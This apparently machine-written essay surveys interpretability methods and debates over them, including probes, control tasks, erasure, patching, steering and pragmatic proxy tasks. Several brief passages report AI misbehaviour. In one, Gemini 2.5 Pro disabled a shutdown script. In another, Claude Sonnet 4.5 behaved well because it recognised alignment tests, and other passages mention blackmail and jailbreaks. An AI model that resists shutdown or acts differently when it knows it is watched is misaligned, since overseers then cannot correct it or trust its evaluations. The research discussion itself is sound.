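The advice to use the strongest probe also suits a few-label test poorly, because the bound is tight only if the probe has enough data to learn from. In six of the eleven languages that Pimentel and colleagues studied, BERT appeared to contain less information about parts of speech than fastText. Their theory rules this out, and they attribute this result to limited training data. One of the six was Basque, with 72,869 training words. With two dozen examples, a large probe could miss most of the information that is there. A simple probe can also miss information, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*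 (2026) notes that a linear probe's failure does not show that the structure is absent.

### Random examples in place of random labels

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses a different kind of control. Its image-based method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), is designed to measure whether a concept such as "striped" affects a classifier's answer, such as "zebra".

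1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and fit a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The direction v at right angles to its boundary is the concept vector.
2. For each zebra photograph, calculate how fast the network's "zebra" score h would change if the activation a moved slightly along v. This is the directional derivative ∇h(a)·v.
3. Report the fraction of zebra photographs for which the result is positive. This is the TCAV score.

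Even a meaningless set of photographs will produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues refit the vector many times, typically 500, each time with a new batch of random photographs as the contrast. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5, the value they take to mean no relationship. The test removed a spurious result that linked "dotted" to zebras. With only 30 pictures per concept, TCAV identified "arms" as the most important of the concepts tried for the class "dumbbell".

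The test protects against an unlucky choice of contrast photographs but not of concept photographs, because all 500 runs use the same concept photographs. Thirty arbitrary pictures will differ from the average picture in some direction by chance, and that difference will bias every run the same way. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average of only 0.54 would be enough to pass.

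A stricter version would also replace the concept's photographs with random ones. Researchers could draw a hundred sets of 30 random photographs, fit a vector to each, and check how many produce a score as far from 0.5 as "striped" does. They could test head location the same way by placing three boxes at random on the animals, fitting the readout to them, and scoring it on the true heads. If random boxes did nearly as well as head boxes, the readout would not have learned to find heads from the labels.

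### Which controls survive with a handful of labels

Control tasks are now routine, though researchers use the term for several procedures. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the original version, which assigns each word a random tag. Barez and colleagues describe a looser version, in which the labels are random and need not be tied to the words. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the control shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs ten times. The control probes stayed at the baseline, while the real ones reached 94% to 100%.

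The looser versions of this control can be much easier to pass. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for concepts such as ambition on thousands of generated sentences. As a control, they randomised the training labels and tested the probes against the true labels. Accuracy fell to about 50%, which they took as evidence that the probes had not learned the concepts themselves. But random training labels are unrelated to the true ones, so even a probe that could memorise a great deal would average about 50%. Hewitt and Liang's version avoids this problem because the arbitrary rule also holds in the test set.

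Abdelwahab and colleagues report a better control in the same paper. They compressed the activations until the ambition probe had only 80 parameters, and at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B it still scored 80%, compared with 91% for the full 4,096. A probe that small can memorise very little of a training set of about 8,300 examples, though its 80 dimensions would be more than enough to fit any labelling of 24.

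Word-by-word control tasks also lose their value when labels are scarce. A probe can only learn a word's arbitrary tag if that word appears in its training data, so its control score cannot exceed the share of test words it has already seen, plus lucky guesses on the rest. If two dozen training words cover a tenth of the test set, every probe will score badly on the control, and every probe that does well on the real task will look selective. This complicates Hewitt and Liang's finding that using fewer training sentences made part-of-speech probes more selective. They suggest that real grammar takes fewer examples to learn than arbitrary tags do, which would favour few-label tests, but some of the gain in selectivity comes from the lower limit on control scores.

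Shuffled labels are still useful for ruling out luck. A researcher can refit the readout under many shuffles and count how often its score on held-out examples matches the score with the real labels. The number of possible shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. The labels of three positive and three negative examples can be arranged in only 20 ways, including the correct one, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. With twelve of each, there are 2.7 million arrangements, so the p-value can be far smaller.

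Controls are more convincing when they target a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate successful from unsuccessful states along a chain of reasoning, where earlier positions succeed more often. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, to measure how much a probe could gain from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another, so they were detecting more than position. *Excess Separability* (2026) looks for signs that a model was trained on its test questions. It requires a random-label control and a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions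 it compares.

A rival classifier of this kind needs no extra labels, so it would suit the three-box test, where position in the crop is the obvious nuisance variable. However, someone has to think of the nuisance variable beforehand.

None of these label controls measures what a readout's designers built into it, such as the explanatory graph's assumption about stable positions. Measuring that requires replacing the trained network with an untrained one while keeping the readout and labels the same.

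## The view that only interventions show what a model uses

Suppose a readout learns to find animal heads from three labelled boxes, but fails when researchers repeat the test on an untrained network. This is good evidence that training made heads accessible, but the network might still tell dogs from herons by fur and feathers alone. The readout uses only the activations and the labels, so its score can't show what later layers do with the information, however few labels it needed.

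Many researchers conclude that only interventions can show which concepts a model uses. They count a concept as the model's own only if changing it inside the network changes what the network does. Barez and colleagues, who hold a version of this view, don't count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, partly because later layers may never use the property that a probe decodes.

Defenders of decoding can reply that training shapes the earlier and later layers together, so the earlier layers would be unlikely to represent heads in an easily decoded form unless the later layers used them. If networks kept only the information their task required, they would usually use the information that can be easily decoded from them.

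### Properties that a network encodes without needing them

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested that assumption by probing networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The probes looked for tense and whether the subject and object were singular or plural. Some networks learned only from sentence pairs in which the property didn't help determine the answer, and others learned from a sample of the same size without that restriction. When the networks also learned their word vectors from scratch, so that the vectors couldn't bring in grammatical information from earlier training, probes decoded the property about equally well from both groups.

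This result is less surprising given that ordinary training doesn't penalise a layer for passing on information that later layers ignore, so much of what is in the input survives by default. But the result came from ordinary probes, not few-label readouts. It shows that information can be present without being used, while the few-label test mainly measures how accessible information is. An unneeded property might still take more labels to find than a needed one, and a defender of the test could reasonably ask for a comparison of the two.

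Later work compared decoding directly with causal effects. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) paired each probe with a matched causal test at successive stages of training. Probes could read directions long before those directions affected behaviour, and at most model sizes and training stages the directions had no effect. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* studied small networks trained on sequences of balanced brackets, whose correct structure is known. Probes could decode features such as nesting depth and which open bracket was due to close next, but these features differed in their causal roles. The title of *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a study of image models that count objects, suggests that a network can also use information that probes cannot decode. If so, a failed few-label test would not show that a network lacks a concept.

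### Erasing a property and measuring the loss

The classic way to test for use is to remove a property and see what the network can no longer do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which predicts missing words. If a probe finds part of speech along a direction v of length 1, the simplest removal is

h′ = h − (v·h)v

This sets the activation's component along v to zero and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. One removal is rarely enough because other directions may carry the same property, so the method fits a new linear probe to what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats until linear probes do no better than guessing. The modified activation then continues through the network. Removing many directions does some damage whatever they represent, so a fair comparison removes the same number of random directions.

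Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe could decode a property from BERT's representations and how important that property was for BERT's predictions.

Researchers using other interventions have found that networks do use the information that probes decode. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers used a probe to locate an older kind of language model's information about whether a subject was singular or plural. Altering that information influenced the model's behaviour. The paper also describes AlterRep, a method that changes BERT's encoding of a grammatical feature to its opposite. In "the man that the boys know is here", the verb agrees with "man", not the nearer "boys", so choosing the right verb depends on identifying where the clause about the boys begins and ends. Changing BERT's encoding of these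 boundaries affected its choice of verb in the way English grammar predicts.

An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. The animal network might compute the head's position in two places, so that erasing one copy changes nothing. It might also use the head's position for something nobody measured, such as telling a sleeping heron from a hunting one. Interventions are even harder to interpret in DINOv3, the vision model behind some of the newer few-label systems, because it outputs activations for other programs to use and gives no answer that an intervention could change until someone attaches a task. For such models, any conclusion about what the model uses depends partly on the chosen task.

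### A truth probe, taken apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied what a successful probe detects. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a mid-sized language model, factual statements on subjects such as cities and inventors, and told it to answer deceptively. A probe direction w, applied to the activations just before the model answered "True" or "False", separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

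They used an SAE with 16,384 latents to break the activations into parts, and ranked the latents in two ways. The first ranking used |w·dᵢ|, where dᵢ is the direction of latent i, to measure how much the probe's score changes per unit of the latent's activity. The second used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which measures how much that preference changes for a small change in the latent's activity. Only 12 latents appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, which is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still leaves the two lists mostly different.

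Tiwari and colleagues then removed 16 latents at a time by subtracting their contributions from the activation, and counted how many answers changed.

| Latents removed (16 in each case) | Answers changed (%) | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Best at reproducing the probe's score | 17.6 | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.164 |
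| Highest gradient | 5.4 | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

Removing the latents most aligned with the probe moved the probe's score more than three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. It changed fewer answers even though it removed more of the activation's length, 13.9% compared with 5.7%.

The paper's title suggests a wider gap than these numbers show. Erasing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model did use at least some of what the probe decoded. The set of latents in the top row of the table had almost as large an effect, and Tiwari and colleagues chose it without consulting the model's answers. They selected latents that reproduced the probe's score on actual statements. The ranking that did badly was based only on directions, not on how active each latent was. They draw this narrower conclusion themselves.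 In a few-label test, then, the latents with the largest weights in a readout may not be the ones the model relies on, even when the model uses the information.

The answers they measured also varied too little to depend much on whether a statement was true. Before any intervention, the model answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements for which they give detailed counts. That may be why erasing a direction with an AUROC of 0.98 left more than four fifths of the answers unchanged.

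### Controls for interventions

A researcher has to find a concept before intervening on it, usually by fitting a direction to labelled examples. Every doubt about readouts then applies to the intervention too.

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence saying an expert had picked a certain wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested credited the cue in at most 1.8% of cases. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the models still used information about the cue while writing their explanations.

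In the most promising case, a fitted direction predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95. Changing the activation along this direction had a clearly larger effect than changing it along a random direction with matched geometry in all three runs. Many studies would have stopped at this comparison, but Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction by the same procedure after scrambling the cue labels. Changing the activation along that direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the cue named. This is probably because any direction fitted to real activations tends to follow the ways in which they vary most, and later layers are sensitive to those variations.

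Eftekharizadeh recommends reporting only the excess over the scrambled version:

specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀)

Here Δ(I_C) is the effect of intervening on the fitted direction, and Δ(I₀) is the effect of intervening on the scrambled one. This is close to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, but it uses effects instead of accuracies. In a few-label test, the scrambled direction could come from a readout fitted to randomly placed boxes.

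An intervention that has no effect also needs a control. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) set out to test whether an answer that a probe can decode partway through a model's written reasoning controls the model's final answer. The researchers first checked their intervention at the point where the model states its answer, by pushing the activation towards a different candidate answer. The model's answer changed in none of 400 cases. They had decided beforehand that such a failure would make the experiment uninterpretable, so they drew no conclusion from it. Without that check, they could have mistaken a failed intervention for evidence that the model ignores the decoded answer.

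Even a working tool can remove too little or too much. If it leaves half of the head information in place, the animal network may give the same answers and appear not to use heads. If it also removes information about eyes, ears and the presence of an animal, the answers will change whether or not the network has a concept of a head. In *How Reliable Are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby and colleagues (2025) use "completeness" for how fully an intervention removes the target information and "selectivity" for how well it preserves other information, which differs from Hewitt and Liang's use of the term. Every method they tested traded one against the other. They combine the two in a harmonic mean, which penalises imbalance. For example, a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 give 0.64, below the ordinary average of 0.7. A researcher who reports that erasing "head" changed the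 network's answers should also report what else the erasure removed.

### Patches and maps that succeed too easily

Patching avoids some of this damage. It copies part of the activation from a run on one input into a run on another, so each part comes from a real input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda pointed out in 2023 that patching can still mislead when the copied part is a direction that researchers searched for.

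A network with two numbers in its activation, h = (p, q), is enough to show the problem. Let p be +1 for a beak and −1 for a snout, and suppose that the later layers ignore p completely. Let q be 0 for every photograph, though the later layers would answer "heron" if it ever rose to 1. The network must then be telling dogs from herons by some other route. Now take the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 and patch from a heron, (1, 0), into a dog, (−1, 0):

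h′ = h + (v·h_heron − v·h)v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Since q is now 1, the network answers "heron". The direction v also separates beaks from snouts perfectly, so it passes both a decoding test and an intervention test. But the network never uses p, and q never varies with beaks. The patch used the ignored signal, p, to switch on a normally dormant pathway.

One check is to split v into the part that the later layers ignore, (1, 0), and the remainder, (0, 1), and patch only along the remainder. In this example that patch has no effect, because q is 0 in both photographs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this way of detecting illusions can also reject explanations that its proponents consider sound. They blamed the illusions found in practice on how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The disagreement is over how often real networks behave like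 the example, not over its arithmetic.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a more general problem with causal abstraction, a framework for showing that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers propose an algorithm with named variables, such as "has a beak", and an alignment map that rewrites activations so that each variable has its own coordinates. They then run the network on two inputs, swap one variable's coordinates, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. The share of matches is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

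Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter and colleagues prove that without any restriction on the map, and under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm. Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's variables, and use them as the new coordinates. After a swap, the map's inverse only has to produce an activation that leads the later layers to the required answer. The map itself then carries out the algorithm, much as a large probe can learn its task. In their experiments, such maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the random models could not do.

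Testing on new inputs rules out a map that has only memorised its answers, but not one that computes the algorithm itself. Restricting the map to linear functions helps, but it assumes that networks store concepts linearly. Without that assumption, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that there is no known case of a pretrained large language model holding a causal variable in a non-linear form, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do so. Linear maps therefore seem a reasonable default for language models, but researchers who rely on them still have to show that a random network fails the same test.

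### Requiring decoding and intervention together

Because readouts and interventions can both mislead, some researchers require a concept to pass tests of both kinds. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, sets three increasingly strict requirements. A probe should work on ordinary new inputs. It should also work, without retraining, on inputs altered to change the property. Finally, editing the signal in the activation should have the same effect as changing the input. For the animal network, a researcher could move the heron's head in the photograph and check that the readout follows it. The researcher could then move the head signal in the original activation and see whether the network responds as it did to the edited photograph. Comparing the two responses guards against edits that work only by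 pushing the network into a state no photograph would produce.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, turn a similar idea into axioms for a complete account of a network. A function α translates activations into symbols, as a probe does, and a function γ translates symbols back into activations. The symbols read from each stage must match those the explanation computes. Replacing the network's activations with ones rebuilt from the explanation's symbols must also leave its final answer unchanged. Both conditions must hold on all but a small fraction ε of inputs. Palumbo and colleagues note that interchange-intervention accuracy doesn't directly check whether the internal steps match. Their axioms do, which makes it harder for an explanation to pass by producing the right outputs through the wrong steps. However, a researcher who allowed α and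 γ to be arbitrarily complex would face Sutter's problem again.

Complete accounts exist only for small networks. For larger ones, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, combine decoding and intervention on 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as intellectual honesty and overclaiming. A language model wrote 1,000 short stories for each side of each pair, about two million in all. The matched stories share a setting and differ mainly in the concept. The feature is the difference between the average activations for the two sides:

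v = μ_concept − μ_opposite

Scherbakov and colleagues also tried much smaller samples, which are directly relevant to few-label tests. With eight stories per side, the vector separated new stories well, with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93 depending on the model. But two vectors computed from different sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. With 128 stories per side, the AUROC rose to between 0.985 and 0.997 and the similarity to between 0.91 and 0.93.

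A simple model makes sense of these numbers. Treat each vector as the true direction plus independent noise, with the squared size of the noise inversely proportional to the number of stories. The similarity between two vectors is then

|s|² / (|s|² + |e|²)

where s is the true part and e the noise. Starting from the figures for eight stories, the model predicts a similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 for 128, as observed. (For 500 stories it predicts about 0.98, slightly below the measured 0.994.) It also implies that each eight-story vector is 47 to 51 degrees away from the true direction, and that the noise makes up more than half of its squared length. A few-label readout can therefore succeed while its direction is mostly noise. Anyone who uses that direction for an intervention will be changing a good deal besides the concept.

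For their main tests, Scherbakov and colleagues used vectors from all 1,000 stories per side. They searched 128,000 real chats and 128,000 passages of web text for places where the activation pointed most strongly along each vector, then had another language model judge whether the marked words expressed the concept. Every concept pair had at least one confirmed example in each of three model families, and at least 1,025 of the 1,036 pairs had 16 or more. This shows that the vectors work outside the invented stories. The test is lenient, though, because the search kept up to 128 candidates per side, and some passages would qualify by chance for a common contrast such as formality against casualness.

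They then tested the vectors by steering, or adding a multiple of the vector to the activation while the model writes. The prompts concerned the concept's theme without favouring either side. A judge scored each response from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, relevance and fluency. The harmonic mean of the three scores averaged 1.18 to 1.27 at the best settings for each model. One model, asked for a post about whether people can change their circumstances, wrote about determination when steered towards hardiness and about a harsh reality when steered towards helplessness.

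Steering shows that a model responds to the vector when someone adds it, which is weaker than showing that the model relies on it when left alone. The largest additions were half the typical length of an activation, and a push that large could activate a dormant pathway like the one in the two-number example. An experiment on jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to produce harmful text, comes closer to ordinary use. The attacks shifted the model's activations along several safety-related vectors, and pushing the activations back reduced harmful outputs without making the model refuse more harmless requests. Because this intervention reversed a change that the attacks had produced, its success is better evidence that those vectors matter to the model's behavior.

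## The view that usefulness is what matters

Pragmatists want to judge interpretability by its practical results. If pushing a model's activations back along a few vectors stops a jailbreak, that result is worth having whether or not the vectors are the model's own concepts. Neel Nanda and the interpretability team at Google DeepMind argued for this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and instead measured progress by performance on practical tasks.

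### What a proxy task can validate

The team starts with a distant goal, which it calls a North Star, such as stopping future models from behaving differently during tests. Nobody can study future models yet, so researchers pick a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. A proxy is good enough if success on it should make researchers believe they are closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, linear probes and steering, and develop new ones only when those fail.

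Sometimes the simplest methods don't involve activations. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script about to shut it down. The team read the model's reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

The standard for a proxy task depends on whether researchers are offering a method or a belief about the model. A method should beat simpler methods on the task. For a belief about the model, Google DeepMind asks for a non-trivial prediction that turns out to be right, and comparisons with other methods matter less. The prediction should also make sense to someone who doesn't care about interpretability. The team considers "This latent is causally meaningful and seems to represent awareness of being tested" weaker evidence than finding that a vector made from prompts about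 testing changes how often the model resorts to blackmail. Researchers who can't find a suitable proxy task after exploring an idea for a couple of weeks should usually move on.

A few-label test can provide evidence for a method or for a specific claim about a latent. If an SAE locates heads better than a linear probe on the raw activations when both use the same three labelled boxes, that favours the SAE as a method. The prediction that latent 2,041 will find heads is also stated in ordinary terms, but whether it is non-trivial depends on b, the chance of success if the claim is false.

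Google DeepMind gives an example of how to keep that chance low. Researchers using SAEs to study hallucination found latents that seemed to activate on people and things the model knew facts about. Steering with these latents could make the model invent answers instead of admitting ignorance, or say it didn't know the answers to simple questions. Many vectors can disrupt a model's "I don't know" answers, so the effect alone proves little. The team found it interesting because they hadn't used refusals to answer in the search for the latents. The explanatory graph has the same advantage over the And-Or graph, since learning its patterns required no part labels.

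### The study of harmful intent

The team changed course partly because of its own experience with SAEs. It had spent much of 2024 on them, at first trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately with a given number of active latents. It found it hard to say what a better score meant. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing SAEs on the practical task of detecting prompts that ask for help with something harmful. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

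The test prompts differed from the training prompts in several ways. Some contained a harmful request with a jailbreak, and others contained alarming text with a harmless instruction.

| | Training and validation | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of prompts | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Four | Two others |
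| Innocent instructions | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat in capitals; list synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

The linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the shifted test. The shifted test score is the impressive one, while the training score means little because a linear probe in 3,584 dimensions may be able to fit almost any labels for 4,046 examples.

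The SAE probes did worse. No probe on a single latent could fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 latents could, and they also did well on validation prompts, but they lost more accuracy than the linear probe on the shifted test. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

They also fitted linear probes to the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. With the original SAE, this lowered AUROC by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on the shifted test. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similarly negative conclusion across a much wider range of datasets. The DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority.

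Other harm probes have generalised much less well. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a probe on Gemma 3 4B that scored 98.8% on prompts like those in its training set but only 7.5% on HarmBench and 11.9% on AdvBench. The paper examines whether such probes detect harmfulness or superficial patterns.

The two results can be reconciled. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so the low percentages mean that most of these requests scored below a fixed threshold. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks prompts. If all the new prompts, harmful and harmless, scored lower than the old ones, the probe could miss most of the harmful ones and still have a high AUROC. Smith and colleagues also trained their probe on disguised harmful prompts and alarming but innocent ones, which probably helped. But a monitor needs a threshold, so the AUROC of 0.999 makes such a probe look more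 ready for use than it is.

### Useful readouts and true findings

In an early version of the study, one of the best latents for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues found that only the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The latent was useful for classifying that dataset, but it had nothing to do with harm. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the main comparison. Removing them probably helped the linear probe as well, so the SAE, which had revealed the problem, contributed to the result that counted against it.

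The linear probe may also be useful without matching any one concept in the model. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, and that the probe may combine many other concepts, such as danger, violence and the typical style of a jailbreak. What counts as harmful also depends on who writes the labelling rules. Smith and colleagues admit that if the concept is this fuzzy, it is surprising that the probe generalised so well.

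If the model has no concept of harmful intent, even a perfect SAE, with one latent for each of the model's concepts, would have no latent for it, so the SAE's failure doesn't show that its latents are wrong. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* raises the possibility that SAEs faithfully capture the model's concepts but not the ones people want, and says this would make them much less useful in practice. The SAE may also have failed because it missed the relevant concepts, or because it represented accidental patterns just as well as real ones. Smith and colleagues guess that several of these explanations are partly right. So a failed task is a good reason to choose another tool, but it is weaker evidence about what the model represents.

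A finding can also be true without being very useful. The latents for familiar people and things passed an intervention test, but Google DeepMind says this work mattered less for what it revealed about hallucination than as evidence that SAEs can discover things nobody was looking for. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, Nanda treats truth and usefulness as separate requirements. An objective task helps researchers avoid fooling themselves, but they also need a reason to think the task matters.

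Nanda rates SAEs as good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but worse than simple methods at detecting or changing a known concept. Few-label tests always involve a known concept, because someone has to label the examples. These tests therefore measure SAEs on the kind of work they do less well, and a poor result gives little evidence about their value for discovery.

### What happens when the proxy goes wrong

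The main worry about proxy tasks is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss a model that deceived strategically. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could stop tracking the goal, and to replace it when that happens. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, replies that this advice leaves out who should check, when and how, and that researchers could waste a lot of work before noticing the problem.

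A partial answer is to avoid optimising for one of the measurements. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave in 0% of alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers computed a vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, roughly "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind points out that it would have been a mistake to search for vectors that raised this rate. The rate was informative only if the researchers didn't optimise for it, though they could optimise for suppressing the model's awareness of the test.

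Even then, the number depends on what the vector represents. If the vector also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but calls it an important possibility to check. The worry is reasonable because a vector from one pair of prompts will include anything else that differs between them.

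Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) generalise this worry in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also solve the proxy but fail at the real goal. For example, a readout for question marks and a readout for harm could have scored equally well on the uncleaned data. Pragmatists can reply that they rule out such explanations by testing on shifted data, as the harmful-intent study did. This reply is good for the shifts they can test, but weaker for future models, which they care about most.

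Critics also worried in 2026 that judging interpretability by a metric would come at the expense of understanding. A method can improve a detection rate without showing how the model works, and a real discovery may be less effective than a well-written prompt on every safety task. If projects continue only when they score well on the metric, researchers will abandon the discovery.

Pragmatists answer that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Google DeepMind cites an exercise in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. But the team concedes that the investigators also had the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes tasks that should be harder to solve without learning about the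 model's internals, such as predicting the results of interventions.

Others think that partial understanding will not be enough. Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares using a method without knowing why it works to fixing software by changing settings until the problem goes away. Nobody can tell when such a fix will stop working. Gao prefers tests such as replacing a model's activations with ones predicted from an explanation and checking that the model performs as well as before. But every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests of this kind that Gao and others can devise, so for now researchers have to use weaker ones.

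A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that full understanding is possible, because no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and hidden structure anywhere in the model could invalidate an answer about one part. The commenter also finds it unclear how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one if the aim is only to give more reliable answers.

### What makes a finding real

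Pragmatists count a finding as real if it supports correct predictions outside interpretability. They don't need a list of the model's true concepts, and Smith and colleagues are unsure whether such a list exists. Barez and colleagues argue that calling a feature a "borzoi detector" partly reflects a human choice, and that several descriptions may fit the same causal evidence. If so, it makes sense to prefer the description that predicts best on new tasks.

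This standard is weaker than either reading of "the model's own concept". A probe that mixes twenty concepts can meet it, and so can a direction the model never uses. Pragmatists can accept this as long as the parts of the finding they depend on are true. A biologist who wants to record where herons hold their heads only needs to check that the head-finder works on photographs like hers. Someone who wants to predict what the animal network will do when a heron's head is hidden behind reeds also needs to know whether the network relies on heads.

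## What a small number of labels rules out, and what it does not

The case for few-label tests depends on a readout being unable to learn a concept from a handful of examples. One direct check is to compare trained and untrained networks while varying the number of labels.

### Untrained networks fail when labels are scarce

Zhang and Bowman (2018) made this comparison with LSTMs, an older type of language network, in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They trained some networks to predict the next word and others to translate, to predict the neighbouring sentence, or to reproduce their input. They left others untrained, with random weights. Then they froze every network and trained a probe with 1,000 hidden units on its activations.

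The probes labelled each word with either one of 45 parts of speech or one of 1,327 "supertags", which describe how a word combines with the words around it. Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on all the labelled sentences, on a tenth of them and on a hundredth. The table compares the first layers of their largest bidirectional language model and an untrained network. The "lookup" column shows the score from giving each word its most common tag in the training sentences.

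| Accuracy (%) | Trained | Untrained | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, all labels | 96.7 | 93.8 | 89.9 |
| Parts of speech, 10% | 96.0 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Parts of speech, 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |
| Supertags, all labels | 93.0 | 85.4 | 71.6 |
| Supertags, 10% | 90.1 | 77.0 | 68.3 |
| Supertags, 1% | 83.9 | 62.0 | 62.3 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the untrained network was only 3 points behind with all the labels, but with 1% of them it fell 20 points behind and did worse than the lookup.

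Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that an untrained LSTM still mixes neighbouring words into each activation in a regular way. Given enough labels, a probe can identify the nearby words and memorise the tags that go with each combination. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word. The probes did better on untrained networks than on any trained one. The untrained activations therefore contained more usable information about nearby words, but a probe needed far more labels to extract grammatical information from them.

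This is the best evidence that a probe's success is more informative when labels are scarce. If success means 90% accuracy on parts of speech, a probe on an untrained network succeeds with all the labels or a tenth of them, so success with that many labels is weak evidence of what training produced. With a hundredth of the labels, only a probe on the trained network succeeds.

Even 1% of the training data is still a lot of labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count 950,028 labelled words in the same training sentences, so 1% is about 9,500 words. That is an average of about 210 for each part of speech but only about seven for each supertag. The supertag results are therefore closer to a few-label test, and the trained network's score fell there too, by 9 points. The trend suggests that untrained networks would do even worse with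 two dozen labels, but it doesn't show how trained networks would perform.

Copying a sentence takes little grammar, and the networks trained to reproduce their input did worse than untrained ones when all the labels were used. One of them scored 84.0% on supertags, against 85.4% for an untrained network. With 1% of the labels, the trained network did better, scoring 69.4% against 62.0%. Part of the reason may be that training gives similar words similar vectors, so a label for one word helps with others. Beating an untrained network with few labels therefore shows that training made the task easier to learn, but training may have done so without producing the concept in question.

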